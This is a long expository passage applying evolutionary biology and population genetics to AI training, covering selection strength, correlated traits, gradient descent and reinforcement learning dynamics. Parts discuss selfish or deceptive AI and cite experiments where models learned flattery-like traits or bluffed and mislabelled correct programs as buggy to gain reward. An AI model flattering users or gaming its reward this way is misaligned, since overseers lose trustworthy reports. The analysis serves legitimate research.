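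The trait may also be genetically linked to other traits that selection pushes in the opposite direction. Or a worsening environment may hide genetic change, for example when animals evolve to be larger while food becomes scarcer. Selection may also be strong when there is little heritable variation. In Soay sheep, according to Kingsolver's 2012 review, harsh years brought strong selection on birth weight but little genetic variation in it, while good years brought the reverse.

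Newcomers can undo the effects of selection. *Gene flow drives periods of both evolutionary stasis and change* (Evans, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2026) tracks the number of eggs per nest in great tits on a Dutch island over 44 years. Outside the years of a selection experiment, only 3% of the selection differential turned into genetic change from one year to the next, compared with an expected 11% (half the heritability, because only females lay eggs). When the researchers left out birds that had arrived from elsewhere, the figure rose to 8%. These estimates have wide margins of error. In the experiment, eight years of selection for smaller clutches in the west of the island and larger ones in the east reversed the original genetic difference between the two groups.

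Some wild populations do evolve at about the predicted rate. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* reports this for the dates on which red deer gave birth, and *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird* reports a similar match for the migration dates of common terns. *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* notes that the equation is usually reasonably accurate in breeding programs and laboratory experiments. A developer who scores models on a trait and builds the next ones from the best is in much the same position as a breeder. Predictions about which traits will spread through an open market are more like predictions about wild populations, so they deserve less confidence.

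### When the direction of selection changes

The time-to-spread formula assumes that s is constant. If s varies, each generation multiplies the odds by its own factor, and a bad generation can cancel a good one. A variant that starts at 1% with a 10% advantage makes up about half the population after 48 generations. If its rivals then gain the same advantage over it, it falls back to 1% after another 48. If the advantage reverses every ten generations, the variant moves back and forth between 1% and 2.6%, and while it is that rare, chance may eliminate it. At four model releases a year, a trait with a 10% advantage would spread from 1% to 99% only if developers or customers kept favoring it for 24 years.

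A reversal after the variant has reached fixation has no such effect, because no rival variants remain to recover. The old variant would have to arise again or come from elsewhere.

Some reversals of selection in nature are well documented. Bell describes a drought in the Galápagos in 1976–77 that left mostly large, tough seeds, which only finches with big beaks could eat, so beaks became deeper. Heavy rain in 1983 then favored plants with small, soft seeds, and within a few years beaks had roughly returned to their former size. *Genomic Evidence of Rapid and Stable Adaptive Oscillations over Seasonal Time Scales* (Bergland, Behrman and colleagues, 2014) identified hundreds of genetic variants in fruit flies that rose and fell in frequency with the seasons. According to Georgia Tech, James Stroud often saw selection on lizards reverse from one year to the next. Over the whole period the reversals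 largely cancelled out, and the species hardly changed.

It is harder to say how common such reversals are. Bell argues that strong, fluctuating selection is normal. In most of the cases he collected, s varied over time by more than its average size, which implies frequent changes of direction, though he concedes that sampling error may have inflated the variation. In *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent* (2012), Morrissey and Hadfield corrected a large set of repeated field estimates for sampling error, which removed about 90% of the variation over time and many of the apparent reversals. In the 2012 review, Kingsolver's group considers Morrissey and Hadfield's measure of consistency too generous because it counts differences between species and kinds of trait as evidence of constancy, but agrees that there is little support for frequent reversals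 in most populations.

Selection appears to fluctuate more in genetic data. *The genomic scale of fluctuating selection in a natural plant population* (Kelly, 2022) tracked about 1.86 million variable sites in the DNA of a wildflower for 23 generations and found 1,796 with significant signs of fluctuating selection and only 40 with signs of steady selection in one direction. The gap is partly due to the method, which can miss strong, steady selection because it soon removes the variation at a site. Still, many sites in different parts of the genome changed direction in the same years, which drift would not produce.

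The field studies therefore don't justify assuming that selection usually reverses. But an AI developer can deliberately reverse it between one release and the next.

### Short and long horizons

Even when conditions follow a fixed pattern, the trait that wins over ten generations can differ from the one that wins over a thousand. Suppose each member of variant A leaves ten copies in 99% of generations. In the other 1%, a disaster strikes the whole lineage at once and no member leaves any copies. Each member of variant B always leaves 1.1 copies.

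A's average fitness is 9.9, nine times B's. The ratio of A to B grows about ninefold in each good generation, so A can go from 1% of the population to 99% in five generations. But a bad generation eventually wipes A out. A has a 50% chance of lasting 69 generations and a 0.7% chance of lasting 500.

The average is misleading because growth multiplies. After T generations a lineage has grown by the product of its fitness values, w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T. The steady rate that would give the same growth is the geometric mean:

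G = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T)

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so A's geometric mean over any period that includes a bad generation is 0, while B's is 1.1. A lineage can also shrink without any generation of zero fitness. If its fitness alternates between 2 and 0.4, its arithmetic mean is 1.2, but it shrinks by 20% every two generations because 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. After 20 generations it is about 11% of its original size, while a lineage with a steady fitness of 1.05 has grown 2.7-fold.

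It matters that the members of A succeed or fail together. If each faced a separate 1% risk, a large population would lose about 1% of its members per generation and still grow almost tenfold. In Gillespie's model, the penalty for risk shrinks as the population grows because members succeed or fail independently. When they all fail together, a larger population gives no protection. Copies of one AI model are likely to share many of their risks, since a security flaw or a legal ban could affect all of them at once.

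B, the cautious variant, must also survive until the disaster to gain its long-run advantage. If B and A, the reckless variant, each start with half of a population capped at 10,000, B will probably disappear within about five generations, and the chance of a bad generation in that time is only about 5%. When the disaster does come, there will usually be no B left, and the whole population will die out. For B to win, some of its members must live where A can't displace them, such as in a separate market.

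## What limits the variation that selection can act on?

Fixation probabilities and times to spread apply only to variants that already exist. A useful trait may never arise. If it does, it may be linked to a harmful one, or its bearers may fail to pass it on.

### Spandrels and constraints

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) attacks the habit of explaining every feature of an organism as something that selection favored. Its opening example is St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on four rounded arches. A dome built this way has to have a tapering triangular space, called a spandrel, wherever two of the arches meet. The mosaicists used these four spaces for pictures of the evangelists, one in each, which fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them.

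Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the visitor's mistake when they divide an organism into parts and look for the benefit of each. *Tyrannosaurus* had tiny front legs, and a museum label suggested that these helped it get up from lying down. Gould and Lewontin didn't doubt that the animal used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, and the shrinkage may have accompanied the growth of the head and hind legs. In the same way, a language model may use American spelling because most of its training text did. Even if customers like the spelling, that doesn't explain why the model uses it.

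Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists too easily replace a failed adaptive explanation with another one. One researcher put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates less each time. He concluded that males guard against rivals most closely while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless, and that the researcher could have checked this by showing it to a male for the first time after laying. When another group repeated the study on a related species, the males did not attack their mates, and the group proposed a new adaptive explanation to cover both results. An argument that selection favors deceptive AI has the same weakness if its supporters count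 honest behavior as a sign of more skillful deception.

The classic definition of a developmental constraint, from John Maynard Smith and colleagues (1985), is a bias in the variants that an organism's development produces, or a limit on how far they vary, that results from the structure or workings of the developmental system. The equivalent in AI is a bias or limit that comes from how developers build and train a system. These constraints can change. Watson, Mills and colleagues stress in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) that development itself evolves, which alters the variation available to later generations. In AI, a new network design could do the same in a single release.

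Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, replied on behalf of the adaptationists. He conceded that biologists studying social behavior in the 1970s had proposed adaptive explanations faster than they tested them, but argued that these explanations were testable and that many were holding up. He also noted that a large share of the papers citing Gould and Lewontin consider the alternatives to adaptation, explain why they fail in the case at hand, and settle on adaptation. This is a good defense of adaptive explanations that have survived such a comparison, but it doesn't support the argument that a trait will spread among AI systems simply because it is useful.

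### Selecting one trait and changing another

One of Gould and Lewontin's alternatives is that a feature changed because selection acted on another feature, which biologists call a correlated response. The geneticist Russell Lande used mouse-breeding data to show that selection on body size alone also enlarges the brain. The slope he found, 0.35, means that mice bred to twice the body size would have brains about 27% larger.

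Lande also extended the breeder's equation to several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in the mean of each trait over one generation. β lists the selection gradients, here per unit of each trait with the other traits held constant. G is a table, or matrix, of genetic variances and covariances. The variances measure how much inherited variation each trait has, and the covariances measure how far inherited differences in one trait go along with differences in another. For two traits, the equation is

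Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose both traits have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9. If selection favors more of the first trait and less of the second, with β = (0.5, −0.5), the first trait changes by 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 and the second by 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05.

| Selection on the two traits (β) | Change in the two traits (Δz) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.05 and −0.05 |
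| 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.45 |
| 0.5 and −0.45 | 0.095 and 0 |

Selection of the same strength moves the traits 19 times as far when it pushes them in the same direction as when it pushes them in opposite directions. If the covariance were 1, selection could not move them in opposite directions at all.

Suppose the first trait is how helpful users find an assistant and the second is how much it flatters them. A developer who selects only for helpfulness, as in the third row, increases flattery almost as much as helpfulness. To keep flattery constant, the developer has to select against it nearly as strongly as for helpfulness, which reduces the gain in helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.095. An observer who saw only the third row's result might conclude that selection had favored flattery, although the selection gradient for flattery was zero.

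### Why a correlation isn't enough to predict the response

Experiments on the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* show how far the traits of real organisms can change independently of one another. Its wings carry a row of eyespots, each with a white center inside rings of black and gold. The eyespots are so similar that selection on one changes them all. In 2002, Patrícia Beldade and colleagues reported an attempt to change the sizes of two eyespots independently. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) reported a similar attempt for color, meaning the balance of black and gold, and compared the results with those for size.

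The researchers measured 2,254 females for size and 1,056 for color. In each experiment they selected in four directions, two that changed both eyespots the same way and two that changed them in opposite ways, with two separate lines for each direction. In each line they mated about 40 of the most extreme females with randomly chosen males, and they repeated this for ten generations.

Eyespot size responded to selection in every direction. Across the lines, the response averaged about 0.33 of the accumulated selection differential when both eyespots were selected in the same direction, and about 0.31 when they were selected in opposite directions. Some butterflies ended up with combinations of large and small eyespots that nobody had seen in the starting population. For color, the corresponding averages were about 0.14 and 0.02. Ten generations of selection made both eyespots much blacker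 or much more golden, but produced no new combination of a black eyespot with a gold one.

It would have been hard to predict this from the genetic correlations measured in the original stock, which were 0.58 for size and 0.68 for color. In both cases, the starting butterflies varied in the direction that selection favored. However, the estimate for color had a standard error of 0.15, and a true correlation of about 0.9 could explain most of the missing response.

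Allen and colleagues favor a developmental explanation. Cells at the center of each eyespot send out a chemical signal whose strength determines the eyespot's size, so a genetic change can affect one center without affecting the others. Color depends on how the surrounding tissue responds to the signal, and this response seems to be the same across much of the wing. To test this, the researchers pierced young wings where no eyespot normally forms, which makes a new one grow. The new eyespots were more golden in lines selected for gold eyespots than in lines selected for black ones, although nobody had selected that part of the wing. In related species, eyespots on one wing also often differ in size but rarely in color. The researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as the stock happening to contain rare variants for size but not for color.

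If flattery and helpfulness are correlated across existing models, a developer can't tell from the correlation alone whether the two can be separated. That depends on whether they share a mechanism, and the most direct way to find out is to select for one and against the other.

### A useful trait that took 31,000 generations

Richard Lenski's laboratory has been growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988. Every day, the researchers move a sample of each population into fresh broth that contains a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. *E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't make the protein that brings citrate into the cell. A bacterium that could feed on it would have a large food supply to itself. Only one of the twelve populations evolved this ability, after about 31,000 generations, or 15 years.

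Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced it to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The duplication placed a copy of the gene for the missing protein next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

To find out why this took so long, the researchers restarted evolution from 270 samples of bacteria frozen at different times in the population's history. Citrate users arose 17 times, from 13 samples, all from generation 20,000 or later. The original ancestor never produced one, and its rate of doing so was below about one in 2.8 trillion cell divisions. Three branches of the family tree had coexisted for thousands of generations. In the branch that had originally evolved the ability, 8 of 37 samples evolved it again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. Blount and colleagues concluded that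 at least two earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource* attributes part of this effect to an improved ability to use acetate, which *E. coli* releases as it feeds on glucose.

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) inserted the rewired gene into strains from across the population's history and measured its effect on fitness. The gene raised fitness by about 2% in the strain where it first arose and by about 1% in the ancestor, which is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. But it was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%.

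This suggests that different obstacles blocked the trait at different times. Early on, the first step would have helped slightly, but mutations that improved growth on glucose helped more and arose more often, so their carriers would have displaced any early citrate users. Between about 10,000 and 20,000 generations, the first step would have been harmful. By 29,000 generations it was useful again, and the larger gains from glucose had become rare, so an advantage of 2% was among the largest available. Further mutations later let the cells use all the citrate, and the population grew several-fold, but that later benefit could not help the first, weak version spread.

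Researchers still dispute how much the result depended on historical accident. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, acknowledge that no other citrate users arose in Lenski's populations over another 20 years, but they question the usual interpretation of the experiment. Other laboratories have obtained citrate users within weeks by starving *E. coli* with citrate available. Leon and colleagues explain that starvation makes even a weak ability to use citrate extremely valuable and removes the competition from better glucose users. Citrate use therefore took so long to evolve in Lenski's flasks because of the conditions there as well as the rarity of the mutations.

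An AI system's ability to deceive might face a similar obstacle. Skillful deception could bring a large advantage, but clumsy attempts would be a handicap if tests or users caught them. However, while bacteria have to reach a new ability through steps that each survive selection, a developer can foresee the finished ability and put several changes into one model. An AI that designs its successor might do the same.

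### Common forms arrive first

Some variants arise far more often than others. In *Developmental bias and evolution*, Uller describes a study of more than 50,000 fly wings, in which David Houle and colleagues found that mutations produced some shapes often and others rarely.

In 2014, Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis used computer models of RNA to study how the supply of variation limits selection. An RNA molecule is a chain of chemical letters that folds into a shape, and many different sequences fold into the same one. A few shapes account for most sequences, so random mutations produce those shapes repeatedly. The time a shape takes to appear in a population is roughly inversely proportional to its share of all sequences, and these times can differ by many orders of magnitude. In the simulations, common shapes could spread to the whole population because much fitter ones had not yet arisen.

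Suppose one variant has an advantage of 1% and another has 10%, but mutation produces the less fit variant 1,000 times as often. In a large population, Kimura's formula gives each new copy of the fitter variant about nine times the chance of taking over, but the less fit variant is still about 110 times as likely to get established first. The fitter variant can take over later, provided that mutation can still produce it and conditions haven't changed. This problem doesn't arise under Sella and Hirsh's law, by which a large population spends most of its time with the fittest genotype, because the law applies to populations at equilibrium in which mutation favors no genotype.

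Later work found that the forms that arise most often tend to be simple. Martin, Camargo and Louis, in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, studied biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program draws from a short list of numerical genes. Dawkins used them to demonstrate the power of selection by having a person choose which figure to breed from. Martin and colleagues found that random mutations produce some figures many orders of magnitude more often than others, and are strongly biased toward figures with short descriptions. In a figure with few branches, many of the genes have no effect, so many gene settings draw the same picture. Neural networks have a comparable tendency, called inductive bias, to reach some solutions more often than others that score equally well.

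### Survival of the flattest

An advantageous trait can still lose if copying damages it too often. Suppose all possible genotypes were laid out on a map, with the height of the ground showing the fitness of each. Parents on a tall, narrow peak are very fit, but mutations scatter many of their offspring onto the low ground around it. On a lower, broader hill, most mutated offspring are nearly as fit as their parents. When mutations are large enough, the population on the broad hill grows faster, which biologists call survival of the flattest.

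Harris gives a formula for a bell-shaped peak of height f:

growth per generation = f × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions in which genotypes can vary, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation size to the width of the peak. In a two-dimensional example, a tall peak has a height of 2 and a width of 1, and a broad hill has a height of 1 and a width of 10. If the typical mutation has size 1, then ν is 1 on the tall peak and 0.01 on the broad hill. The growth factor is 0.76 on the tall peak and 0.90 on the broad hill, so the population on the broad hill grows faster relative to the other, although its best genotype is only half as fit. If the typical mutation has size 0.1, the factors become 1.81 and 0.99, and the population on the tall peak grows much faster.

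Harris cites experiments with viruses that support the prediction, but he doesn't think the model suits AI systems that design their own successors. The model assumes that mutations are random and equally likely in either direction, but a program that writes its successor makes large, directed changes and is unlikely ever to return to an earlier version. The model may fit repeated retraining better. A behavior that depends on a precise arrangement of parameters might disappear in the next round of fine-tuning, while a cruder version that many arrangements produce could last. Both versions survive when an AI system's file is copied exactly.

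### The evidence an argument about AI needs

Hendrycks's prediction that competition will produce selfish AI agents depends first on how often selfish agents arise. A trait with a 10% advantage will matter little for a long time if it appears in one design in a million, or if its early versions are so crude that they lose customers. Developers can estimate how often a trait arises by training many agents in the usual ways and testing them, although detecting rare traits would require very large samples.

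The advantage might also come from skill or persistence that happens to accompany selfishness in the agents tested. Selecting for skill and against selfishness over several rounds would show whether the two can separate, as eyespot sizes did, or stay linked, as eyespot colors did. If skill keeps rising while selfishness falls, demand for skilled agents does not by itself lead to selfish ones.

Finally, selfishness has to last from one generation to the next. It will if each generation is an exact copy of a file. New training could remove it, so researchers would then have to measure the trait before and after training, and compare the rate at which agents lose it with the advantage it brings.

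## How strongly does gradient descent select?

Natural selection can favor a mutation only after it has arisen at random and affected how many descendants its carriers leave. Gradient descent does not have to test changes this way, because the training program calculates beforehand how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss (the measure of error that training reduces).

Gradient descent is far more sensitive than natural selection to anything that affects the loss. But it does not consistently select for or against traits that don't affect the loss, and in reinforcement learning it can do little to strengthen or weaken a behavior that the system almost never tries.

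### Training a network by mutation

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin et al., 2020) analyzes a very simple way to train a network by mutation. Each attempt adds a random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of m, and keeps the mutated network only if its loss is no higher than before. When m is small, the loss changes almost linearly over the range of a mutation, so only mutations that point downhill survive, and their sideways movements cancel out on average. The average change per attempt is a step of length m/√(2π), or about 0.4m, straight down the slope.

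In a second version, a mutation that raises the loss U by ΔU still survives with probability e^(−βΔU), where β is a constant that sets how strict the test is. The average change is then

−(βm²/2)∇U

where ∇U is the list of slopes for all the parameters. This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate, the number that scales each step, of βm²/2. Whitelam and his coauthors checked the first version on a network with 90 parameters and another with 7,489, both learning to reproduce a sine wave. The average over many mutation runs closely followed gradient descent, but the match broke down for larger mutations.

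The two methods differ in efficiency. A mutation moves a network with a billion parameters by about 31,600m, of which only 0.4m on average is downhill. A gradient step of the same length would make about 79,000 times as much progress if the slope stayed constant over that distance.

The result also concerns averages over many runs, while a developer usually trains a large model once. In the version that lets some harmful mutations through, single runs barely resembled gradient descent. Only one network exists at a time, so there is no equivalent of fixation or competition between variants. The argument extends to a population if mutations are so rare that each spreads or disappears before the next arises, and if a variant's fitness doesn't depend on what the others do. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic report another such equivalence, which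 also holds in a limit.

A more serious objection is that the noise in SGD, which comes from the sampling of data, can push many parameters at once. If two parameters have an average slope of zero, but every example that pushes one up also pushes the other up, SGD will always move them together, whereas independent mutations would move them separately. A trait that depends on the sum of 1,000 such parameters will wander about 32 times as far under SGD as under independent mutations of the same size. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) accordingly models SGD with noise whose size and correlations depend on the current parameters. The equivalence therefore supports the claim that both processes tend to move downhill, but it is a poor guide to how traits drift when the loss doesn't depend on them.

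### The Price equation for a single network

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, takes a different route. He rewrites the Price equation as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, f is the slope of performance, M sets how far each parameter moves for a given slope, b covers other systematic changes such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In a population, M is the table of variances and covariances. A single network has no such variation, but Frank lets the population shrink to a point and replaces the variances with another measure of scale. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate, which is the same for every parameter. A breeder can run out of variation in some direction, whereas a developer using plain gradient descent sets M directly by choosing the learning rate.

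Like the original equation, this one only divides change into parts, and it covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating as well as evolution. It can't by itself predict which traits training will produce.

It does help to work out what one step does to a trait. Suppose the loss L depends on several traits z₁, z₂, …, which in turn depend on the parameters. For a small step with learning rate α, the chain rule gives

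Δzᵢ = α Σⱼ (∇zᵢ·∇zⱼ)βⱼ, with βⱼ = −∂L/∂zⱼ

This has the same form as Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ. The dot product ∇zᵢ·∇zⱼ takes the place of the genetic covariance, and it is large when the two traits depend on the same parameters in the same way. Gradient descent can therefore produce correlated responses, as breeding does. If helpfulness and flattery share parameters in this way, lowering the loss by increasing helpfulness will also increase flattery.

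### How weak a slope can training pick up?

The training program estimates each slope from a batch of examples, so every step contains noise. Suppose that one parameter has a constant true slope g, that the slope on a single example varies around g with a standard deviation of σ, and that each step uses a batch of B examples. The batch average then has a standard deviation of σ/√B. After T independent steps, the slope has moved the parameter by αTg, and the noise has typically moved it by ασ√(T/B). The first is larger when

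g > σ/√(BT)

With σ = 1, a batch size of 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.0003. A parameter with that slope ends up on the correct side of its starting point 84% of the time, and one with twice that slope does so 98% of the time.

The drift threshold follows from nearly the same calculation. After T generations in a Wright-Fisher population of N members, selection outweighs chance if the selection coefficient s exceeds roughly 1/√(NT). But chance alone eliminates one of the variants after on the order of N generations, and setting T to N gives the usual threshold of 1/N. Training has no such time limit because a parameter never becomes fixed, so the effect of even a very weak slope can add up for as long as the developer supplies new data.

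Gradient descent can also select for a rare benefit if the noise is low. Suppose a parameter matters in only one example in 100,000, where its slope is 1. The average slope is then 0.00001, about 30 times too weak to overcome noise with σ = 1. But if the slope is exactly zero on all the other examples, σ is only about 0.003 and the threshold falls to 0.000001, well below the average slope. A network could learn a fact this way if it appears 100 times in ten million examples.

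Real training departs from the formula in several ways. The slope usually shrinks as the loss falls, and it changes as other parameters move. Developers vary the learning rate during a run, and they may reuse examples, which makes the steps less independent. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain SGD, adds momentum and rescales each parameter's steps using past slopes. Many developers also use weight decay, which pulls each parameter θ toward zero with strength λθ. Under a constant slope g, the parameter stops at θ = g/λ. If g = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, it stops at 0.003, so a benefit large enough to stand out from the noise may still change the network very little.

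Traits also usually depend on many parameters. If a million of them each have the slope g and independent noise, the threshold for g falls a thousandfold, but correlated noise can prevent this drop. The formula is best used for order-of-magnitude estimates. It suggests that when a trait lowers the loss on a noticeable share of the data, noise is unlikely to hide the benefit.

### Reinforcement learning and the replicator equation

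In reinforcement learning, the system's own behavior supplies the data, so how common a behavior is matters much as it does in evolution. Suppose a system chooses behavior i with probability pᵢ and receives an average reward of rᵢ for it. Its mean reward is r̄ = Σpᵢrᵢ. Each behavior has a score yᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼe^(yⱼ)

Plain policy gradient moves the scores in the direction that raises the mean reward fastest, which gives

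dyᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

The factor pᵢ is there because changing the score of a rare behavior hardly affects the mean reward. A variant called natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the scores. This cancels the factor and leaves dyᵢ/dt = rᵢ − r̄. Since each probability is proportional to e^(yᵢ), it follows that

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe selection in a very large population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derived the link, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) sets out both versions. With a learning rate of 1, a natural-gradient step multiplies the odds of one behavior over another by e raised to the difference in their rewards, so a reward gap of 0.1 is equivalent to a selection coefficient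 of about 10.5% per step.

Plain policy gradient is slower to reinforce rare behaviors than natural policy gradient. With two behaviors and a reward gap of 1, the probability p of the better behavior grows at a rate of p(1 − p) under natural policy gradient and 2p²(1 − p)² under plain policy gradient. When p is small, the plain policy gradient rate is roughly proportional to p². The table shows how long the better behavior takes to reach a probability of one half.

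| Starting probability | Natural policy gradient | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 5,009 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

The units of time depend on the learning rate, so the important difference between the methods is how fast the numbers grow down each column. Making the behavior 100 times rarer adds 4.6 units of time under natural policy gradient but multiplies the time by about 100 under plain policy gradient. In problems with many successive choices, plain policy gradient can take exponential time or longer, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

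These equations leave out sampling noise. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) adds it and obtains a mixture of selection and random drift much like that in population genetics. The strength of selection is proportional to the learning rate, while the variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate therefore weakens drift relative to selection, much as increasing the population size does.

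A language model has no separate score for each behavior, so the equations might not describe it well. Barzdukas and colleagues built a case where the equations should apply. They trained a small model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions differ only in their labels. They then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only. The model almost always became Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. A model with 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In another version, one character reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Rewarding correct answers to the questions that the Chinese-reasoning character answered raised the share of Chinese reasoning from about 40% to over 90%, although the reward did not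 depend on language.

### Behaviors that almost never occur

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of behaving in a certain way, and the developer samples 100,000 answers during training. The chance that the behavior never appears is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.905

About 90% of the time, then, no reward for that behavior, however large, can have any effect. The developer would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it at least once, and about three million for a 95% chance. The same limit applies to training a model on the best of its own answers.

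Even a behavior that does appear gets little reinforcement while it is rare. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, analyzed GRPO, a common method that samples several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If an answer contains one of two behaviors with probability h, the expected push toward it from a group of n answers is

(n − 1)h(1 − h) × (the difference in expected reward)

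The factor h(1 − h) is the variance of a trait that is either present or absent, so the push is again Price's covariance, the slope of reward on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. The push is 250,000 times weaker at h = one in a million than at h = one half.

Training on written examples can quickly strengthen a behavior that the model rarely produces. If a developer gives the model a demonstration of the behavior, the behavior's score rises at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model produces it. When p is one in a million, this rate is close to 1. Plain policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for the behavior and zero for everything else, would raise the score at a rate of only p(1 − p), or about one in a million. Text that describes deceptive AI systems could therefore make deception more likely before reinforcement learning begins.

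A behavior can also become more common without being sampled, when training reinforces other behaviors that share its parameters. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" earns a fixed reward b, whether or not the answer is right. Answering "buggy" earns r, but only if the model supplies an input that makes the program fail. If the program is buggy, the model finds such an input with probability p, so the honest answer has the higher expected reward when pr is greater than b. When the researchers set pr at three times b, two models also began to call correct programs buggy, and recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. That mistake could never earn a reward, because no input makes a correct program fail.

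Their experiments also show that an advantage can change during selection. On logic problems with a similar reward scheme, the researchers set the initial expected reward for honesty 5% below the reward for bluffing. In four runs, honesty declined at first, but the remaining honest attempts became more accurate and so earned more. The models finished 68% to 85% honest. In four control runs, honest answers started with the same average reward, but it was assigned at random, so becoming more accurate did not increase it. Honesty collapsed in all four control runs. The initial selection coefficient was the same in both groups, so it could not have predicted the different outcomes on its own.

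### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or amplify them?

If training can't reward what never happens, reinforcement learning might only make a language model use its existing abilities more often. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, but could lower pass@k for large k, meaning that the original model solved more of the problems when given enough attempts.

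*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces most of one model's gain from reinforcement learning to a small number of decisions that redirected the rest of the answer. Training had raised the four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the original model write the answers but replaced its next token (a word or part of one) wherever the trained model's first choice was different. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" was enough to reach 13.2%. Making it favor its own most likely answers more strongly brought no consistent gain, so training had done more than strengthen the model's existing preferences.

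Other experiments found new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, while others became unsolvable. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a run on a trillion-parameter model in which pass@1024 rose early and then leveled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The model's earlier training also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on partly trained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but after the models had been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, it mainly improved pass@1.

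Results are mixed on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems only if earlier training had included chains of two. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had trained on, and puzzles whose solutions had a form it hadn't seen.

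Part of the disagreement is about when to count an ability as absent. A solution with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 77% chance of not appearing in 256 attempts, but it will appear about 100 times in 100,000 training attempts at similar problems. Training can then make it common, and a test that missed it in 256 attempts before training will record it as a new ability. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave the model a teacher's guidance on a few such problems, after which some attempts succeeded and ordinary training could reinforce them.

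The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning usually amplifies existing abilities, and that new ones arise where the original model occasionally succeeds or already has the component skills. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) supports this, reporting that the model's internal representations stay largely unchanged and that performance improves most on easy problems. Measuring how often a model deceives on the training tasks beforehand would therefore help predict whether reinforcement learning will make it deceptive. Training has far more instances of deception to reinforce if the rate is one in 1,000 than if it is one in a billion.

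### Traits that leave the loss unchanged

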